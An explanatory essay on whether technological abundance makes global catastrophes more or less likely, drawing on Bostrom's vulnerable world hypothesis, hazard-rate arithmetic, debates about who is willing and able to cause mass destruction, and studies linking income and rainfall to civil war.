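# How technological abundance affects the likelihood and severity of catastrophic risks

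## What abundance, catastrophe and risk mean here

Technological abundance is a condition in which advanced technology makes most goods, services and capabilities cheap and plentiful. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or wrecks the world economy for years. Philosophers, economists and technologists disagree about whether abundance would make such an event more or less likely, and about how much damage the event would do. Cheap energy, food and medicine might remove many reasons for fighting, and would help pay for hospitals, stockpiles and early warning systems. But the same technological progress can also make weapons cheap, and may one day let a few people do things that now require a government.

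### Abundance of what?

"Abundance" has recently become a political slogan. Lindsey (2025), in *Abundance and Dynamism*, lists a bestselling book by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, several policy organisations and an annual conference that all use the word, and asks what the abundance is supposed to be of. The answer matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, because people use the word for three separate things. Material abundance, or goods per person, is how much food, energy, housing and medicine the average person can have. The frontier is the set of things that at least someone can do, however rich or expert they have to be. Access is how many people can use a given capability, and how much money, skill and time they need to use it.

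DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA strands to order, shows how each can change while the others stay the same. Suppose that a few closely monitored companies make all the world's synthetic DNA and sell it only to licensed drug makers. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) suggests roughly this arrangement as a safeguard. If the companies' costs fall and the drug makers pass on the saving, vaccines get cheaper for everybody. Material abundance has grown, but the same people can make the same things as before. Now suppose that one laboratory, after years of work, learns to assemble a genome far longer than any before it. The frontier has moved, but household incomes haven't changed. Or suppose that a cheap desktop machine goes on general sale and makes only the strands the companies already made. The frontier is where it was and incomes hardly change, but thousands of people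 can now do at home, unsupervised, what only a few monitored companies did before.

The three often move together, since a new technique usually gets cheaper and easier with time, but the delay can be very long. Nuclear fission pushed the frontier out enormously in 1945, yet Bostrom notes that more than seventy years later only nine states had the bomb and no group outside a government was believed ever to have had one. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a history in which a battery, a piece of metal and some glass would have been enough. The explosion would be just as powerful, but far more people could cause one, and he expects that many cities would be destroyed.

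### Global and existential catastrophe

There is no generally agreed threshold for a global catastrophe. The most useful one here is Bostrom's definition of "civilizational devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts more than a decade. He uses the term to state his vulnerable world hypothesis, that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. Bostrom estimates that 15 per cent is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

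Other thresholds are lower or higher, and which past events count depends on the choice. Sundaram and Mani (2025) compare several in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations' disaster-reduction office. A 2008 book by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković used 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses. The Global Challenges Foundation, in 2016, preferred the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, and Kemp and colleagues, in 2022, a quarter, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people on the review's figure, and perhaps as many as 20 million. The high estimate meets the 2008 threshold but falls far short of the others. Even the Spanish flu, at its highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed 5.4 per cent of humanity. Sundaram and Mani find only two events that scholars have placed above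 the percentage thresholds, the Black Death and a much-disputed prehistoric population crash. There is therefore almost no record of global catastrophes that could show the effect of growing wealth, and arguments about that effect have to rely on smaller disasters or models.

The GDP half of Bostrom's definition fits abundance a little awkwardly because it is a relative measure. If the world were ten times as rich as now and then lost 60 per cent of its output for twenty years, it would have suffered a global catastrophe by this standard but would still produce four times what it produces today. How well people lived on that output would depend on what had broken.

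An existential catastrophe is different because it is permanent. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, define it as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues against defining it as extinction alone. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe runs down, so only premature extinction could be a catastrophe. It also wouldn't be a catastrophe if our descendants slowly evolved into another intelligent and feeling species. And the definition would leave out outcomes that look about as bad as extinction. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilization, and a totalitarian regime that takes lasting control of the world and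 keeps most future people in misery. She suggests that one natural remedy is to count any event at least nearly as bad as premature extinction. She adds that this only picks out terrible events if premature extinction is itself terrible, and on some views about the value of future lives it isn't.

An event can be a global catastrophe without being an existential one, or the reverse. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe on any definition, but it would probably not be an existential one if civilization recovered over the following centuries. A world dictatorship that came to power with few deaths and kept the factories running could fall below both of Bostrom's thresholds and still be an existential catastrophe if it lasted for good. (His phrase "at least as bad as" leaves room to count it as a global catastrophe too.) Greaves points out that nobody living just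 after such a takeover could be certain that it was permanent.

### Likelihood and severity

Risk analysts generally define risk as probability multiplied by magnitude (Baum 2009). A single change can push the two factors in opposite directions, and the Cold War is the standard example. Bostrom writes that early American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis than later ones did. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, meaning that enough of their weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles contributed most to this capability. Many nuclear strategists believe it made war less likely, because neither side could hope to win by shooting first. Meanwhile the arsenals kept growing, reaching 70,000 warheads in 1986, which increased the number of people a war would have killed.

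In a hypothetical case, the chance of war in a decade falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, while the expected death toll if war occurs rises from 100 million to a billion. War becomes half as likely, but the average loss, which is the product of the two, rises from 2 million lives to 10 million. "Safer" would accurately describe only the change in likelihood.

The evidence that nuclear war became less likely during the Cold War is weaker than the evidence that it would have been more severe. Historians can count warheads, but they can only infer the likelihood of a war that never happened. Bostrom reports that experts disagree widely about it. One estimate from near-misses puts the chance of avoiding a nuclear war between the superpowers below 50 per cent, whereas the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that such a war was always very unlikely. Bostrom also cites a former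 commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the United States knew where every Soviet submarine was. If so, the Soviet second strike was less secure than the theory assumed.

Wider access mainly raises likelihood, because more people can make the attempt, while an advance of the frontier can raise the harm that one attempt does. Bostrom isolates the effect of the frontier with two scenarios in which the skill, the labour and the number of possible culprits are the same. In both, five semi-skilled people need a year of work to build their weapon. If the result is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, he thinks most cities would probably survive the existence of such teams. If it is a disease agent that can kill billions from a single release, he expects civilization to last only a few years. Material abundance affects risk less directly, by changing what people want badly enough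 to kill for and how much they can afford to spend on protection.

### Risk over time

Multiplying probability by magnitude describes a single period. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the longer run matters too, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out the standard mathematics for it. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, say per year, given that none has happened yet. Add up the hazard rate over all the years in question and the total is the cumulative risk. The chance of getting through those years is then

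survival probability = e^(−cumulative risk),

where e is the constant 2.718… that turns up wherever something grows or shrinks in proportion to itself. The reason is that each year removes a small fraction of whatever chance of survival is left. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent, 99.9 per cent of the chance remains after one year, 99.9 per cent of that after two, and so on. When the yearly hazards are small, multiplying all these fractions together gives almost exactly e to the power of minus their sum.

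A constant hazard of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to a cumulative risk of 0.1 over a century, which gives about a 90 per cent chance of survival. Over a thousand years, the cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is about 37 per cent. Over ten thousand years, the cumulative risk is 10 and the chance of survival is roughly one in 22,000. With any constant hazard above zero, the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

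If the hazard falls fast enough, there may be some chance of never having a catastrophe. Every path in the table starts with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. In the middle row, the hazard falls to half of that after one century, a third after two and a quarter after three. In the bottom row, it halves every century.

| Path of the hazard rate | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | For ever |
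|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| A half, a third, a quarter… | 93% | 79% | 63% | 0 |
| Halves every century | 93% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The two falling paths are nearly indistinguishable for the first hundred years. In the middle row, the hazard falls towards zero, but the yearly amounts still add up to infinity, so the probability of survival slowly falls towards zero. In the bottom row, the total never exceeds about 0.14. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that long-run survival is possible if and only if cumulative risk is finite.

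A hazard of 0.1 per cent a year is far higher than nature seems to impose. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes, from the fact that our species has lasted at least 200,000 years, that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below one in 87,000. Using the longer record of the genus *Homo* lowers that bound to one in 870,000. So if the total hazard today is near 0.1 per cent a year, humans cause nearly all of it. Some people think it is that high. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, as Sundaram and Mani report, which is about 0.18 per cent a year if spread evenly. Ord acknowledges that this is a personal judgement with wide uncertainty, and critics object that it rests too loosely on the evidence in his own book.

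The arithmetic also means that humanity's long-run chances of survival can improve even if danger rises over the next few decades. Tripling the annual hazard to 0.3 per cent for fifty years adds 0.15 to cumulative risk. If those fifty years led to near-perfect safety, the chance of survival would be about 86 per cent, compared with zero if the hazard stayed at 0.1 per cent for ever. Economists use growth models to study whether wealth buys that sort of safety.

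### Two intuitions about plenty

Many people feel that abundance should make the world more peaceful. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) asks his audience to imagine having a thousand times humanity's current resources. He argues that a group that can count on a share of that wealth has little to gain by seizing its neighbour's share, and would risk losing its own by trying. Cooperation becomes the safer way to get rich. One side's gain in dividing the resources is still the other's loss, but they are competing over a surplus that neither urgently needs. A weaker version of this effect may have already helped to keep the peace. According to Bostrom, some scholars of international relations believe it has, because conquest is much less profitable in a post-industrial economy than it used to be. In a later essay of the same name, Drexler adds that people have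 to understand the prospect of abundance in advance for it to change what they do, and that competition for resources is only one of the causes of conflict.

The opposite intuition is that abundance gives everyone access to weapons. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes at length a warning to this effect from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He argues that most individuals who want to kill at random are disturbed and unskilled, and that these people might gain most from AI that makes mass killing easier. He worries most about biology, where the potential for destruction is very large and defence is difficult. Suppose that one person in ten million would use a weapon capable of destroying a city. If only nine governments can build one, such a person will very probably never get hold of it. If a billion people can, about a hundred of them would use it, even if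 everyone else is content.

Both intuitions can be true, because Drexler is talking mainly about goods per person and Amodei about access. They conflict only over how many would-be killers want something that more goods would give them. Of the reasons Bostrom lists why someone might destroy a city once it became easy, only extortion is obviously about money. The others are ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, delusion, and curiosity about what would happen.

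## Removing a constraint and removing a motive

Suppose two people would each destroy a city if they could, one for a ransom and the other out of hatred. Neither can, because they can't get plutonium. If everybody becomes comfortably rich, the extortionist may lose interest, but the other will hate the city as much as before. If somebody invents a bomb that needs no plutonium, both can go ahead.

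In this example, wealth removes a motive and the new bomb removes a constraint. A constraint is anything that stops people from doing what they want, such as a lack of money, skill, materials or helpers. Removing one frees people to act, whatever their reasons. A motive is a reason for acting, and abundance can remove it only if it came from deprivation. Abundance therefore makes nearly everyone more able to act, but it makes only some people less inclined to do harm.

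Higher incomes relieve a shortage of money, but materials and skills can stay scarce in a rich world, as plutonium has. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, estimates that the energy released by a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion would cost about 50,000 dollars if bought as electricity. The American B83 bomb costs even less, at about 8,000 dollars per kilotonne in 2023 prices. So the price of energy isn't what keeps most people from having nuclear weapons.

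### Easy nukes

In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines a history in which a nuclear bomb could be made from a battery, metal and glass. It changes one constraint, the difficulty of making a bomb, and leaves every motive as it was.

Bostrom's story begins with real events in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's version he also realises how easy a bomb would be to make. He wants to keep the discovery secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret.

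Suppose Albert Einstein helps him convince President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government can't explain the ban without revealing the secret. Universities close their physics departments, and idle physicists wonder together what could be so dangerous. Some of them work it out, and a few tell their colleagues to show off. Scientists in other countries make the discovery for themselves. Before long, any inventive science student could build a bomb.

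The government might then try to confiscate the materials, but they are everywhere, and Bostrom doubts that anyone would find the political will until several cities had been destroyed. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, while police raid homes and shoot people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions and fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb. Even that might not end the danger, because people would rediscover the method once they relearned how to make sheet glass and generate a current.

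The people who destroy the first cities in this story already had the same hatreds and delusions in 1933, but nobody had noticed most of them because they could do little harm. Bostrom sees some of the same motives in today's computer hackers, who have extorted city governments and also done damage out of ideology or curiosity. He expects that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a computer.

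### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, so continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely.

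The hypothesis makes an exception for a civilization that has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The condition has three features, and today's world has all of them:

- States have only a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch people closely enough to make it almost impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it.
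- The world has only a limited capacity for global governance. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have diverse motives, across the whole recognizably human range. Many act largely for money, power, status or comfort. A few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

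The threat of punishment is little use against the apocalyptic residual, even if the police are certain to catch every culprit.

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability. This is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. His argument for expecting devastation in such a case is statistical. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to do a thing like this, however cruel or self-defeating it is, so a large enough population will contain people who want to. If enough of them have the means and nobody can reliably stop them in advance, the attacks will happen. The attackers don't have to work together, since a few hundred people who each destroy one city would do as much damage as a conspiracy. (His other types of vulnerability,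 such as a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first, need only ordinary motives.)

Bostrom points out that the number of willing people may also grow once the first attack makes the idea widely known. Amodei makes a similar point about murder in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later. He thinks the shift happened because murderers copy one another, not because technology changed.

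Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, not that it is true. Nielsen doubts that anyone could test it in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies and people can explore only a tiny part of them. Even if a cheap invention wiped us out, that wouldn't prove that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. Many positions are possible between the two.

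Nielsen also argues that the danger of an invention depends on what else a society has. Fire is much less dangerous in a town with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade, and whether a new germ causes a pandemic depends on the immune systems of the people exposed to it. The urn metaphor is misleading here because the same ball could be black in one society and grey in another.

He nevertheless takes the hypothesis seriously. He argues that an easy way to cause enormous destruction could exist even if it has never come about by chance. Random processes produce only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands the physics can look in the right place. Expertise in older technologies may not help much in judging whether a new weapon is possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew a great deal about naval weapons,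 was certain that the atomic bomb would never go off.

### Counting the willing and able

A sum with invented numbers shows how much depends on access. Suppose again that one person in ten million wants to cause mass destruction, which is 800 people out of 8 billion. Suppose also that one person in 100,000 is able to do it, and that being able has nothing to do with wanting to. The expected number of people who are both willing and able is

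8 billion × 1/10 million × 1/100,000 = 0.008.

The chance that at least one such person exists is then a little under 1 per cent. If cheaper technology makes one person in 100 able, the expected number rises to 8, and at least one almost certainly exists.

Now suppose that prosperity halves the number of people who want mass destruction. The expected number of people who are both willing and able falls from 8 to 4. If each attacker destroys one city, half as many cities are destroyed. But if one attacker can start a catastrophe alone, the risk barely falls, because the chance that at least one such person exists is still about 98 per cent.

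Nobody has measured the share of people who would do this. Bostrom finds it plausible that no threat would deter some people, and that they make up more than one in a million. That would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. If one in 100 of them had the means, at least 80 could do it.

Most of the change in the sum comes from moving from one able person in 100,000 to one in 100. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anything like this is happening. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he notes that many people in technology believe things such as guns, germs and hacking are letting smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage, but says he has never seen data showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index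 of how lethal different weapons are in theory. Lethality rose very rapidly up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon was only about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage done by small groups.

On this evidence, the frontier has moved a long way but access to mass killing has hardly widened. This is good evidence against the view that individuals have been getting steadily deadlier for centuries. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, because in his scenario the data would have shown nothing unusual until Szilard's secret got out. It also predates the AI systems that worry Amodei, whose company estimated in mid-2025 that its models might double or triple a would-be attacker's chance of success in some areas relevant to biological weapons. That estimate concerns ability and does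 not measure how many people would try.

Hanson's second objection is about method. Lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law, and he thinks the same may be true of policy for the future. For any unlikely disaster that more government would prevent, there may be an equally unlikely one that more government would cause, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other. Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing in his paper about the drawbacks of stronger policing and global governance because, he says, people already know them well. Hanson replies that there may be drawbacks nobody has thought of yet, and that someone should look for them.

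### Skill and motive

The calculation assumes that people who want mass destruction are as likely as anyone else to be able to cause it, which has probably never been true. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, came close to saying so in his magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He mentions Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy thinks we are lucky that Kaczynski wasn't a molecular biologist.

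Joy writes mainly about the loss of constraints. Building a nuclear weapon required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. But he expected that individuals and small groups would be able to misuse genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics without large facilities or rare materials, so that "knowledge alone" would be enough. Because the products could copy themselves, the damage would spread beyond what one person had made.

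Amodei quotes Joy and adds that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today is probably resourceful, stable and disciplined, with a doctorate in molecular biology and a promising career to lose. Such people seldom want to kill strangers for no benefit to themselves. A disturbed loner may want to, but he usually lacks the patience and training. Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by coaching the loner through the work over weeks or months, giving him the ability of a trained virologist.

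Suppose the correlation is such that people who want mass destruction are a hundred times less likely than the general population to be able to cause it. The table shows how many of the 800 willing people would then be expected to be able to cause it.

| Ability of people who want mass destruction | If one person in 100,000 is able | If one person in 100 is able |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred times less likely than average | 0.00008 | 0.08 |
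| The same as average | 0.008 | 8 |

If access widens but still requires the sort of discipline that dangerous people lack, the expected number rises only to 0.08, which means about an 8 per cent chance that even one such person exists. If anyone can use the new tool, the expected number rises to 8. Wider access multiplies the expected number by 1,000, and losing the correlation multiplies it by another 100.

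The factor of 100 is invented. Amodei argues from cases and gives no figure. Kaczynski avoided capture for nearly twenty years, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin nerve gas and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. These people combined skill with the wish to kill, and Amodei takes their fame as a sign that the combination is rare.

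Terrorists tend to be fairly well educated, which looks like evidence against Amodei. He replies that if an attack is hard to carry out, nearly everyone who succeeds will be skilled, whatever the would-be attackers are like as a group. If a thousand people want to commit an attack that takes a scientific education, and ten of them have one, all the successful attackers will be educated even though 99 per cent of the group isn't. The reply is sound, but it also means that we can't learn much from the education of known attackers about whether Amodei is right. He points instead to crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings, where unskilled people who want to kill do so.

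The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that making a new method available may not lead dangerous people to use it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and has little to offer someone with military fantasies. It might also take months, and many disturbed people would give up. Amodei would bet that attacks won't start as soon as they become widely possible. But he calls this lack of motive very flimsy protection, because motives can change for no reason and some ideological terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, have been very patient.

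### Could there be fewer people who want destruction?

Bostrom considers four ways of making a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective policing, and effective global governance. Material abundance might help change motives by making some people less desperate or less angry. But he thinks changing motives has little to offer against Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which a technology is so destructive and easy to use that a small number of people could devastate civilization. Some of these technologies would be fatal if even one person with access wanted to use them, so the number of such people would have to fall to zero. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, devastation might require a willing person in each of several hundred cities, but he considers that a very low bar too.

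Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. The figure is low because nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. If a technology makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people, he considers it roughly equally likely that the true number is a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore also extremely uncertain.

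Suppose that 1,000 people are willing and able to attack, and that this is enough to devastate civilization. On Bostrom's assumption, the number needed is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. Reducing the attackers to 500 prevents devastation only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000. That range takes up about 30 per cent of the top band on a logarithmic scale, and the top band has a third of the probability, so the risk falls by about 10 per cent. Halving a million attackers would reduce the risk by only about 5 per cent, because there would be six bands instead of three.

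The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If we knew that a particular weapon could destroy only one city, halving the number of attackers would halve the expected damage, as in the earlier calculation. Bostrom also makes an exception for the first few years of a technology, when perhaps only specialists in one kind of laboratory can use it. Screening applicants for those jobs could then substantially reduce the risk, and would give governments time to prepare a more lasting solution. In a note, he allows that if many people became slightly kinder, they might support better institutions, which could matter more than the direct effect.

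The astronomer Milan Ćirković is more hopeful. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects to treating the residual as a fixed list of people. Its members change, and he believes totalitarianism is an important part of what turns someone into one of them. His main example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, a Chinese astrophysics student, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that governments work against totalitarian movements and try to deradicalize people who have already lived through them. He thinks shrinking the residual would gain time even if it never reached zero. It could also prevent some attacks, since some probably need a minimum number of people working together.

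Ćirković's example is a character in a novel, so it doesn't show how many real people totalitarianism has made destructive, and he gives no estimate. He is surely right that the number can change, but Bostrom's calculation doesn't assume otherwise. They disagree about how much a feasible reduction would achieve. The example is also awkward for Amodei, because Ye is both brilliant and murderous. It offers little support to believers in abundance either, since Ye's grievance is over cruelty and her chief ally is an American billionaire with extreme views about ecology. If they are typical, political freedom would do more than wealth to reduce the residual.

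The two proposals could also conflict. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones and AI looks for signs of an attack. He estimates that it would cost 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP, so abundance could make this kind of policing affordable. Ćirković worries that surveillance would bring a creeping totalitarianism that radicalized more people, which would then seem to justify more surveillance. Nielsen also dislikes the panopticon. He asks whether people could design surveillance with very strong guarantees that it would protect their freedoms, but he doesn't yet have a design. Bostrom accepts that his system could become a tool of oppression, and leaves open whether it would be worth having.

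Bostrom thinks a general halt to technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours keeping certain constraints in place. One of his examples is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could make nuclear fuel a little cheaper but could also let people produce bomb material with less energy and in smaller plants. He argues that a small saving on electricity wouldn't make up for that risk.

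### Synthetic nitrogen

The invention of synthetic nitrogen compounds removed both a motive and a constraint. Farmers use nitrogen compounds as fertilizer, and armies use them to make explosives. In the late nineteenth century, a major source for both was nitrate from the Atacama Desert, on the Pacific coast of South America. Chile fought Peru and Bolivia there from 1879 to 1884, in a war that began with a dispute over Bolivia's taxes on a Chilean nitrate company. Chile won and took both countries' nitrate lands.

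In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a practical way to make ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in the air. By 1913 the chemical company BASF was producing it on an industrial scale. Once other countries had their own ammonia plants, they no longer needed to control nitrate deposits in the desert to fertilize their crops, and the Chilean nitrate trade collapsed between the world wars. By common estimates, the food of nearly half of humanity now depends on synthetic fertilizer. In this case, abundance removed a motive for conquest that scarcity had created.

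The same chemistry removed a constraint on Germany during the First World War. The British navy cut off Germany's supply of Chilean nitrate in 1914, but German factories were soon turning ammonia into nitric acid, and the acid into explosives, in enormous quantities. Many historians believe that Germany would otherwise have run short of ammunition long before 1918. The new supply of nitrate helped Germany keep fighting, and it gave the main powers no reason to stop because they weren't fighting over nitrate.

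At first only governments and large firms could use this, because the process needs high pressures and expensive plants. Individuals gained access later, through the fertilizer itself. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a bomb made mostly from ammonium nitrate, which farmers bought by the tonne. He was motivated by hatred of the federal government, which cheaper food would not have reduced. Causing more damage with conventional explosives also requires making and delivering more of them, which is one reason wide access to fertilizer has led to terrible crimes but not to a global catastrophe. Several governments now restrict sales of ammonium nitrate to the public, which has made it somewhat harder to build a bomb while still allowing farmers to get fertilizer.

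## Which motives for mass violence depend on scarcity

We can sort the motives for mass violence by asking who would still want to fight if everyone's real income rose tenfold overnight but the income ranking stayed the same.

| Motive | Effect of plenty for everyone |
|---|---|
| Food, farmland, income | Removes most of the reason to fight, if people trust the supply to last |
| Grievance, humiliation, insecurity | Relieves hardship, but leaves the unfair treatment, the insult or the fear |
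| Ideology, revenge, status, a wish for human extinction | Little or none |

The top row includes land only as a source of food and income. Someone who can buy cheap food has less reason to fight over a field, unless the field is holy or holds the graves of their ancestors. Insecurity is in the middle row because wealth lets people buy walls and guards, but also lets the neighbour they fear buy more weapons. Status is a positional good, meaning its value depends on having more of it than others, so making everyone ten times richer does not create more of it.

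Most violent groups contain people with different motives. A rebel commander may want power while his recruits want wages. If prosperity makes recruits hard to find, it can stop the commander even if he still wants power, because he needs their help. This protection disappears if he gets a weapon that he can use alone.

### Income and civil war

Most of the evidence comes from civil wars, because there have been enough of them to compare. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) covers 161 countries between 1945 and 1999 and counts 127 civil wars that each killed at least 1,000 people. It estimates that 1,000 dollars less income per person, in 1985 prices, was associated with 41 per cent greater odds of a war starting in any given year. In an otherwise typical country, the chance of a civil war starting within a decade was 18 per cent at an income of 573 dollars per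 person, 11 per cent at 1,995 dollars and 1 per cent at 9,505 dollars.

The political scientists Fearon and Laitin think prosperity prevents rebellion more by strengthening governments than by weakening people's motives to rebel. Most of the civil wars they studied were insurgencies, fought from the countryside by small, lightly armed bands, often with only a few hundred or a few thousand active rebels. Such a band survives only as long as the army can't find it. Poor countries tend to have few rural roads and badly paid police, and some let their soldiers loot villages, which drives the villagers to the rebels.

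Fearon and Laitin also tested whether grievances make civil war more likely. Among countries with similar incomes, dictatorships were no more likely than democracies to have a civil war. They also found no higher risk where incomes were more unequal, or where the state discriminated against minority languages or religions. They accept that grievances often motivate rebels, but they think grievances are too common to predict where a war will break out.

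Other research suggests that these studies may have measured the wrong grievances. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War* (2011) compares the wealth of ethnic groups within a country, using maps of where each group lives. In highly unequal societies, groups much richer or much poorer than the national average fought more often than groups near it. Poverty alone can't easily explain this, since the rich groups fought too. A tenfold rise in everyone's income would leave the ratios between the groups unchanged.

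In a study of about 45 civil wars since 1960, the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler also found that economic conditions predicted war better than grievances did. They first attributed this to greed, but later emphasized opportunity, meaning that rebellions start where rebels can find money and recruits. Young men are cheaper to recruit if they would otherwise earn very little. Fearon and Laitin allow for this effect but believe the strength of the state matters more, partly because income predicts war better than male schooling or the share of young men in the population, though they say this evidence isn't conclusive.

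The effect of abundance depends on which explanation is right. If people join rebel armies mainly because wages are low, better-paid work should reduce recruitment. If weak policing is the main cause, abundance helps only where governments spend the added wealth on finding rebels. Even then, police who can find a guerrilla band may miss one person making a weapon in a laboratory.

Comparing rich and poor countries may also overstate how much growth will reduce the risk of civil war. The income of the median country roughly doubled between 1950 and 1999, which according to Fearon and Laitin's model should have cut its odds of civil war by about 35 per cent. Yet civil wars kept breaking out at a steady rate of about 2.3 a year. Fearon and Laitin don't know why, but they suggest that some countries stayed poor while others grew, that small arms became easier to get, and that knowledge of how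 to run an insurgency spread. The last two would be cases of wider access to weapons and knowledge cancelling out the benefits of higher income.

### Rain as a natural experiment

Poverty and war may occur together because poverty causes war, but war also causes poverty, and a corrupt government could cause both. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, tried to separate these possibilities using rainfall. Most African farms have no irrigation, so a dry year reduces a country's income, but civil war doesn't affect rainfall. If wars follow the falls in income that rainfall predicts, those falls probably helped to cause the wars. This method works only if rain doesn't affect war in some other way, for example by making roads impassable.

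The three researchers studied 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. They found that a drop of five percentage points in annual growth raised the chance of a civil conflict, defined as fighting with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, by more than 12 percentage points in the following year. Such conflicts occurred in 27 per cent of the country-years they studied, so the chance rose by roughly half. To their surprise, the effect was about the same in richer African countries as in poorer ones.

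The result became one of the most cited in the field, but other researchers soon found problems with it. In *Rain, Growth and Civil War*, Jensen and Gleditsch (2009) objected that the data included countries whose troops were fighting in another country's civil war. The estimated effect shrank when they counted only wars on a country's own territory.

Ciccone (2011), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, found a more serious problem with Miguel and his colleagues' use of year-to-year changes in rainfall. Rain usually returns to normal after an unusual year, so an ordinary year after a very wet one counts as a sharp fall even though there was no drought. Ciccone showed that the link between rainfall and conflict came largely from conflicts two years after heavy rain, which makes little sense if drought is the cause. In data through 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and civil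 conflict.

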